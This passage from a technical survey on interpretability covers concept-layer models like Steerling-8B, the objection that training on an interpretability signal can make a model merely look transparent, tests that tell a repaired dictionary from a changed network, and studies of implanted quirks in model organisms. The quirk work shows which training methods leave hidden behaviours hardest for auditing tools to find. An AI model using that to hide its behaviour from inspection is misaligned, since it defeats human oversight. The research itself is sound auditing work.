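In the most direct comparison, Ismail and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion language models at three sizes, with and without the concept layer, using the same data and underlying transformer. At each size, average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without the layer. They describe the layer as a fixed tax, meaning a small overhead that doesn't grow with the model.

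Madsen and colleagues tested this more systematically. For a given amount of computing, they trained four to six model sizes, estimated which size would have the lowest loss, and repeated this for four budgets. They then fitted a power law to the lowest losses,

$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations used in training. A more negative $\alpha$ means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. A separate fit estimated the minimum loss that each kind of model would approach with unlimited compute and data.

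| Kind of model | $\alpha$ without the layer | $\alpha$ with it | Fitted minimum loss without the layer (nats) | With it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.857 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.658 | 1.942 |

The company concludes that the concept layer imposes a small, fixed performance penalty, and the fits give no sign that the penalty grows with scale. Extrapolated, they even imply that concept models would eventually outperform their counterparts without the layer, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the layer's disproportionate size in small models. Every model uses the same list of concepts, so the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling. The smallest concept models therefore waste much of their capacity, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. This distortion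 also makes the fits a poor guide to the layer's effect at 8 billion parameters.

The comparison's compute budgets span about a 50-fold range, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, although the company describes it as covering three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without the layer overlap only between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$. The company's figure appears to include Steerling, which used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations and has no matching model in the comparison.

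The fit to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72, which is decent for such a long extrapolation. But the loss added by the layer is the difference between Steerling's loss and that of an otherwise identical model without the layer. If the fitted minimum for plain diffusion models were right, that model could not get below 2.66 nats, and the layer would add at most 0.06. But the 90% interval for that minimum runs from 1.95 to 2.84, so the fit is consistent with almost any amount of added loss.

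For Steerling itself, the company compares benchmark scores with those of open models of similar size:

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K (grade-school math) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
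| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The company estimates that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and Steerling comes within about 10% of their average score. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from the two math benchmarks. On the other five, it averages 61.8, while they average about 64. Math was a focus of its mid-training, a shorter second stage that raised its GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4.

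These models differ from Steerling in data, compute and, in most cases, architecture, so they can't substitute for a version of Steerling trained without the concept layer. The scores show that a network with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, though not a leading model, but they don't show how much better it would be without the layer.

### Training on an interpretability measure

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, calls the concept loss an obvious case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a network on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The network may learn to produce the right signal while still computing in some other way. According to the post, Steerling could then look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

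Most of the company's own measures can't be used to answer this, because training optimizes them. Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning it gives a higher score to text with the concept than to text without it about 96% of the time. The concept loss trains it to do this, and detecting a concept doesn't show that the network uses it, as the company itself argues about probes.

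Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale on all four of their measures, but three of those correspond closely to training losses. No pretraining loss directly targets the fourth, the match between concepts and their names. It had reached 3.73 out of 5 by the end of pretraining, which is evidence that most directions point toward suitable words.

If an experimenter changes a known concept's activation by $\delta$ and holds everything else fixed, including the residual $\varepsilon$, the logit changes by $\delta K_i^\top W_y$. An active concept therefore nearly always has some effect, so the objection is wrong if taken literally. The residual must be held fixed because, if the network recomputed it after the edit, $\varepsilon$ would cancel the change and the output would stay the same. It is harder to establish whether Steerling computes its output through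 the named concepts when no one edits them.

The company's main intervention is steering with a concept's own direction. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tried this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A language model scored the results. The average score for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the text kept 84% of its original quality score. Madsen and colleagues ran a similar test on 72 random concepts, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 2:

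| Model and method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly works, with some loss of quality. But this is weak evidence against the objection, because adding a direction to the last activation directly raises the logits of matching tokens, even if the network never uses the concept on its own.

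In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts also failed to activate under any amount of steering. The layer detects a concept with $f$ and writes it to the output with $K_i$, but no pretraining loss trains the two to match. For these concepts, adding the direction that the concept writes did not make the network detect it. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the absence of injected concepts during training.

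The company therefore added two losses during mid-training. One rewards the network for activating an injected concept, and the other for giving more probability to words typical of it. Steering scores rose afterward, but the losses train for nearly the same thing the test measures. This overlap is less of a concern because, in a shorter trial, the concept score was 1.208 without the losses and 1.244 with them. Ordinary mid-training may account for most of the rise in that score. The losses raised the text quality score more, from 0.989 to 1.139.

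Suppression addresses the objection more directly because it can remove something the network was using. Nguyen demonstrates it on a prompt about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit, removing the tenancy-law concept's contribution at the concept layer. This is the right kind of intervention, but one example can't show how often it works or whether other concepts make up for the one removed.

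Madsen and colleagues describe a different method, which pushes the activations away from the concept and lowers the logits of only the tokens that match it. Earlier, when they simply subtracted a publishing concept's contribution, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Lowering the logits of matching tokens should work in any language model, much like a list of banned words, so the method's success wouldn't show that Steerling relies on the concept.

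A stronger test would switch off all the named concepts at once, hold the discovered concepts and the residual fixed, and measure the rise in loss. A small rise would support the forum post, because it would mean that the network's predictions depend mostly on the discovered concepts and the residual. Switching off named concepts one at a time, across many texts, could then show whether each one affects what its name suggests and little else.

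A researcher could apply Lai and Heimersheim's method to the dense layers beneath the concept layer by training fresh sparse dictionaries on the middle layers of a small concept model and of its twin, then comparing the loss gaps. A smaller gap in the concept model would mean that the concept layer had also made the network below it easier to decompose. If the gaps were the same, there would be little reason to think that the concept layer helps beyond the last step.

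## Telling reduced distortion from a changed network

The loss gap can narrow by the same amount whether the dictionary improves or the network changes. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens and which tests can tell the two cases apart.

### Two repairs with the same score

Suppose a network reads two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and outputs

$$y = 0.1u + v$$

Both $u$ and $v$ average zero. The variance of $u$ is 9, the variance of $v$ is 1, and their covariance is 1.5, so $v$ tends to be high when $u$ is high. A dictionary summarizes the pair with a single latent, $z = u$, and its decoder direction is $(1, 0)$, so the network receives $(u, 0)$. Reconstruction training favors something close to this latent because $u$ accounts for 90% of the variance, although $v$ matters far more to the output. The spliced network outputs $0.1u$. Its error is $v$, and the variance of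 that error, 1, serves as the loss gap here.

One way to reduce the error is to retune the decoder. With the direction $(1, a)$, the error becomes $v - au$, and

$$\text{Var}(v - au) = 1 - 3a + 9a^2$$

is lowest at $a = 1/6$, where it equals 0.75. The other way is to leave the dictionary alone and raise the network's weight on $u$ from 0.1 to $0.1 + 1/6$, or about 0.267. The spliced output is then the same as with the retuned decoder on every input, so the error is again 0.75.

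Neither repair recovers $v$. Both estimate it from $u$, as well as the correlation allows, and they differ only in where the estimate is stored:

| | Before | Decoder retuned | Network retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance with the dictionary in place | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Error variance with the dictionary removed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Change in output when the latent rises by 1, dictionary in place | 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
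| Change in output when the same edit is made in the original network | 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.1 |

This example deliberately starts with a badly fitted decoder. Given $z = u$, the decoder that reconstructs best is already $(1, 1/6)$, and with that decoder, changing the network's weights would gain nothing. So in a linear network, host adaptation can only fix what a well-fitted decoder would also fix. Real networks are not linear, and the best correction can vary from token to token, so adapters may still help a fully trained dictionary. But the example makes it less surprising that the gains Karvonen measured from different repairs were not additive.

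### A perfect output from the wrong activations

End-to-end training also changes the encoder. The most useful single latent for the output is $z = 0.1u + v$, which is the output itself. Any decoder $(a, b)$ with $0.1a + b = 1$ then gives a perfect result, but the activations that reach the network can be almost anything:

| Latent | Decoder | Network receives | Output error | Activation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
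| $u$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(u,\ 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $0.1u + v$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0,\ 0.1u + v)$ | 0 | 9.09 |
| $0.1u + v$ | $(10, 0)$ | $(u + 10v,\ 0)$ | 0 | 101 |
| $0.1u + v$ | $(1.73, 0.83)$ | $(1.73z,\ 0.83z)$ | 0 | 4.90 |

A dictionary that output only zeros would have an activation error of 10. The decoder $(10, 0)$ has ten times that error but still produces the right answer every time.

Training on the output alone does not distinguish between these decoders. Its gradient always points along $(0.1, 1)$, so the decoder's first entry stays close to its random starting value. With the encoder fixed, gradient descent from $(5, 0)$ ends at about $(5.05, 0.50)$, and from $(-5, 0)$ at about $(-4.85, 1.49)$. Similarly, Braun and colleagues found that their KL-only dictionaries learned different latents from different seeds.

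A reconstruction term selects the decoder in the last row. For this encoder, that doesn't make the output any worse, which fits Karvonen's finding that the term barely affects predictions. Even with the term, the activation error is 4.90, far above the 1 that the simple dictionary started with.

### Why behavior cannot decide

The loss gap, KL divergence and benchmark scores all measure what a network outputs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out what such measurements can establish about how it computes. Suppose an experimenter wants to support a claim about the mechanism and accepts a probability $\alpha$ of asserting it wrongly. Let $D^*$ be the information that each trial provides, on average, for telling the true mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. It is a KL divergence between the outcomes that the two would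 produce, under the best mix of the allowed experiments. An experimenter who wants to be sure of reaching a verdict when the claim is true then needs, on average, at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If the two mechanisms produce the same outcomes in every experiment allowed, $D^*$ is zero and no number of trials is enough.

They built two systems whose outputs, at the delay at which they respond, have exactly the same probabilities for every input. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units, and the other is a chain that passes signals in one direction only. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials. The decoders $(0, 1)$ and $(10, 0)$ are another such pair. Looking at the vector that the network receives would distinguish them, but testing on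 a billion more tokens of text would not.

### What each test catches

Running the adapted network without its dictionary distinguishes the two repairs. Retuning the decoder leaves the network unchanged, while the retuned network is off by $u/6$ on every input. Comparing predictions token by token shows this more reliably than a benchmark average, in which gains and losses can cancel.

Passing the removal test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the retuned network goes back to its old weight of 0.1 and instead gets a unit that adds $u/6$ only when the second input is almost exactly zero, which a few ReLUs can do. On complete activations, the unit is nearly always off and the output is correct, but with the dictionary in place the unit is always on, because the second input is always zero. The removal test misses this new mechanism, which runs whenever anyone studies the network through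 the dictionary. The test is also uninformative for end-to-end dictionaries, because the host network is frozen and therefore always passes.

Comparing activations in later layers with those of the original network can reveal changes that the outputs don't show. If the layer after the splice also had a unit that read $u$ alone, the decoder $(0, 1)$ would send it 0 and the decoder $(10, 0)$ would send it $u + 10v$, so the comparison would expose both despite their perfect outputs. But it can't distinguish the two repairs in the first table, which send identical values onward, so it can't show whether the dictionary or the network is responsible for a change.

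Repeating the training with new random seeds can reveal when the training target doesn't determine a unique solution, as with the decoder's first entry above. It can't reveal an error that every run shares. Every run would give the value 1/6, and the latent would still be a proxy for a variable that isn't one of its inputs. The results also need a baseline, because dictionaries trained only on reconstruction can vary across seeds too.

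Training fresh dictionaries on both networks, as Lai and Heimersheim did in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, removes the co-trained dictionary from the comparison. In the two-variable network, the pair $(u, v)$ is the same before and after the repair, so fresh dictionaries trained on it would find no difference. A difference could appear only at a site after the altered weight. The same is true of adapters placed after the splice. Because two dictionaries trained on the same network may already disagree, a researcher should either train several on each network or compare their scores instead of matching their latents.

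Researchers may be able to do this without dictionaries. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of a small model's performance on subject–verb agreement, and this result is often used to argue for latents instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the task on Llama-3.1-8B with two changes. They read the neurons inside each MLP instead of the MLP's output, which alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and they used a better method to estimate each neuron's influence. When they fixed all but about 200 neurons at their average values, the model kept its preference for the right verb almost completely. When they fixed those 200 instead, the preference nearly vanished. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its place in the network, so a researcher could trace the same task before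 and after adaptation and compare the two lists of neurons directly. This comparison would miss changes in the attention heads, because the lists include only MLP neurons.

A sham control can change what we conclude about a dictionary's effect. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a TinyStories model with a codebook on its MLP and 100 active codes, and its loss was 0.25 nats lower than the pretrained model's. But the sham control, fine-tuned without a codebook, did just as well, so the improvement came from the fine-tuning and the codebook had no visible effect on the loss.

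Dictionaries also need sham controls. In Karvonen's benchmark comparison, the dictionaries trained on reconstruction alone stopped at 475 million tokens, before the final stage, while the others continued to 500 million with a KL term. A sham control would have trained the first group on the last 25 million tokens too, with the same learning rates but no KL term. The extra training would probably have made little difference by then, but some of the changes in the scores were also small.

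The last test is to try an edit that works in the adapted network on the original one. Raising the latent by 1 moves the adapted network's spliced output by 0.267, but adding the same direction to the original network's activation moves its output by only 0.1. The difference shows that the weight has changed. This is the most direct check on circuit claims, because they are about what a latent causes.

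Both passing and failing this test can mislead. The retuned decoder passes because its direction $(1, 1/6)$ does move the original output by 0.267, but someone who had labeled the latent "$u$" would still overstate the effect of $u$ by a factor of nearly three. An edit can also fail only because adaptation has rotated the activations, so that the same content now lies along a different direction.

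A translation between the two networks would solve that problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains a network with very few nonzero weights alongside an existing dense one. It also trains linear maps, called bridges, that convert each network's activations into the other's. Training requires good predictions from any path that mixes layers of both networks. An experimenter could then make an edit in the more readable sparse network and use the bridges to carry it over to the dense one. But good predictions along mixed paths show only that the networks match in behavior, so the bridges would still need testing on edits that training did not include.

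### Which experiments ran which tests

A dash marks a test with no known result.

| Experiment | Dictionary removed | Later activations | Repeated seeds | Fresh dictionaries | Sham control | Edits in the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues, end-to-end dictionaries | Passes by design | Yes | Yes | Not needed | More data for the baseline | Yes, by Lee and Heimersheim |
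| Karvonen, tuned dictionaries | Passes by design | — | — | Not needed | Partly | Partly, through RAVEL |
| Chen and colleagues, adapters | Benchmarks | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| *Resa*, adapters | Benchmarks | — | — | — | Different objective | — |
| Tamkin and colleagues, codebooks | — | — | — | — | Loss and accuracy | Edits in the codebook network only |
| Lai and Heimersheim, from scratch | Always removed | No original | Ten pairs | Yes | The twins | No original |
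| Steerling-8B, from scratch | Uninformative | No original | — | — | Smaller twins | No original |

Removal is uninformative for Steerling because its residual already restores the full activation.

End-to-end dictionaries, which leave the host network unchanged, have been tested most thoroughly. Tests would be most informative for the methods that change a pretrained network, but these have hardly any results beyond behavior. None of the three has had its edits tested in the original network, although this would be easy with adapters because the original weights are still available. If the adapters come only after the splice, the same latents are active in both versions, so an experimenter could change one latent at a time, keep the error term, and compare the effects.

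### How much fine-tuning changes the mechanism

Without those results, the best guide is research on other kinds of fine-tuning. The closest parallel to training a network to work with an imposed part is training it to work after removing one. GPT-2 rescales its activations before each block and again before the output. This operation, called LayerNorm, complicates interpretability because it makes every part of the activation affect every other. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and Schaeffer (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models until they could run without it. The loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03 nats, which means it gave the correct token about 3% less probability on a typical prediction. That increase is less than half the smallest loss gap Delisle and Tan measured in the models described earlier.

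At least one mechanism had stopped working in the models without LayerNorm. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons", which make its predictions more or less certain, and in these models they were inactive. Someone who studied them in the new model would wrongly conclude that they do nothing in the original. These neurons are thought to act largely through LayerNorm, so removing it was likely to disable them. The result therefore shows that a mechanism can stop working entirely while the model's loss changes only slightly, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

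Fine-tuning that removes nothing seems to change a network less. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the task that a well-studied circuit performs, and tracked how the circuit changed. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output. Fine-tuning strengthened the existing name movers and caused other heads to start doing the same job. After three epochs, for example, a head in layer 10 had begun to behave like a name mover. No new kind of mechanism appeared, even with longer training.

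Other studies fall in between. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reviews several. One found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities, and another found that it added a thin wrapper around existing abilities. In a third, training on pairs of better and worse answers left a pretrained ability in place but made the network bypass it.

Low-rank adapters trained briefly to match the original network's predictions probably belong near the gentle end of this range. Codebooks seem closer to the LayerNorm case, because they force every chosen block through a bottleneck and their loss includes no comparison with the original network. These placements are based on resemblance, and the missing tests could show that they are wrong.

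### How different is different?

Any such comparison requires knowing how much mechanisms vary without intervention. He and colleagues measured this variation with interchange interventions. The experimenter runs a network on one input, replaces the activations of a few components with those from a second input, and checks whether the output now fits the second input. The circuit's size is the smallest number of components for which the swap succeeds more often than a chosen threshold.

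Thirty small recurrent networks, trained to report whether a sequence of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, all reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. On the task with Mary and John, every subset of the 14 most influential heads was tested in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five needed two. At a threshold of 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three. In one language model, the number needed rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of ordinary training.

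If a researcher had added a dictionary during that half, it would have seemed to cause the change from two heads to three. This is the best argument for a sham control that covers mechanisms as well as loss.

The counts can also make a small change look large, because a circuit's size is a whole number that depends on a threshold. If the success rate of a pair of heads falls from 95.1% to 94.9%, a circuit of two becomes a circuit of three, although almost nothing has changed. He and colleagues show that the number of trials needed to confirm a size grows with the inverse square of the distance between the success rate and the threshold. Comparing success rates directly would avoid the jump. Redundancy causes a similar problem, because recruiting a copy of a name mover can change the circuit without changing the method the network uses.

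Circuits with different components may still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuit discovery on Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters returned structurally different circuits as the inputs varied, and that these circuits were interchangeable. So if a circuit from the adapted network differs from one from the original, the first thing to check is whether they differ more than two circuits from the original network differ from each other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm meant to avoid this problem by estimating whether two models share an interpretation without having to interpret either. It has worked on toy models and pretrained language models, and it could be used to compare a network before and after host adaptation.

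### The training method affects what tools find

If an adapted network's latents get better interpretability scores than the original's, the difference could come from how the researchers trained the network, even if its behavior is the same and its mechanism is nearly the same. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on a large scale in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

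They trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk. Six added the quirk to a finished model using example conversations, documents that implied it, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh added the quirk during the model's original training on answer pairs, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice. With two base models and some repeats, this made 61 models.

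They adjusted the amount of training so that all versions showed a given quirk about equally often. Nearly all came within 6 percentage points of the version with built-in training. They then applied several interpretability tools. The main one was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It had to identify the quirk from the model's activations on unrelated text.

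How well this worked depended heavily on the training method. The built-in versions were usually among the hardest to read. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models on conversations written by a "teacher" model that already had the quirk. The oracle succeeded 16.3% of the time on the students, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models with the same architecture, even though the students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did. Its success rate was lowest, at 5.6%, on students whose teachers had been trained on answer pairs.

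Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain this. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the cake versions with the training data in two other orders, and the scores barely changed. The tools did poorly on the cake quirk anyway, so the scores had little room to vary, which weakens this check. No method was consistently the easiest or hardest to read across quirks and base models. Mixing in unrelated text, which earlier research had found to hide quirks, substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

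The models may still carry out the same quirk by the same mechanism. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the training data leaves a trace in the activations, which the tools partly detect. A student would have less of this trace because it learns from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers. The results for the Italian-food models fit this explanation. The oracle's accuracy varied widely with the training method when it read the change in activations between the base model and the trained one, but was about the same for all the models when it read the trained model's activations directly.

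Chen and colleagues' adapted networks and Lai and Heimersheim's regularized ones went through training that their originals or twins did not. If that training left marks, a tool might score the two networks differently for reasons unrelated to how either one predicts text. Testing with several unrelated tools would help only a little, since all of them could pick up the same mark. The random-direction control that would suit *Resa* would help here too, because it would carry most of the marks of training without the dictionary's content. Szablewski and colleagues studied models with about a billion parameters and artificial quirks, so their numbers provide little direct evidence about dictionaries. They tried sparse dictionaries as one of their tools, but got too little valid signal to include them in the main results.
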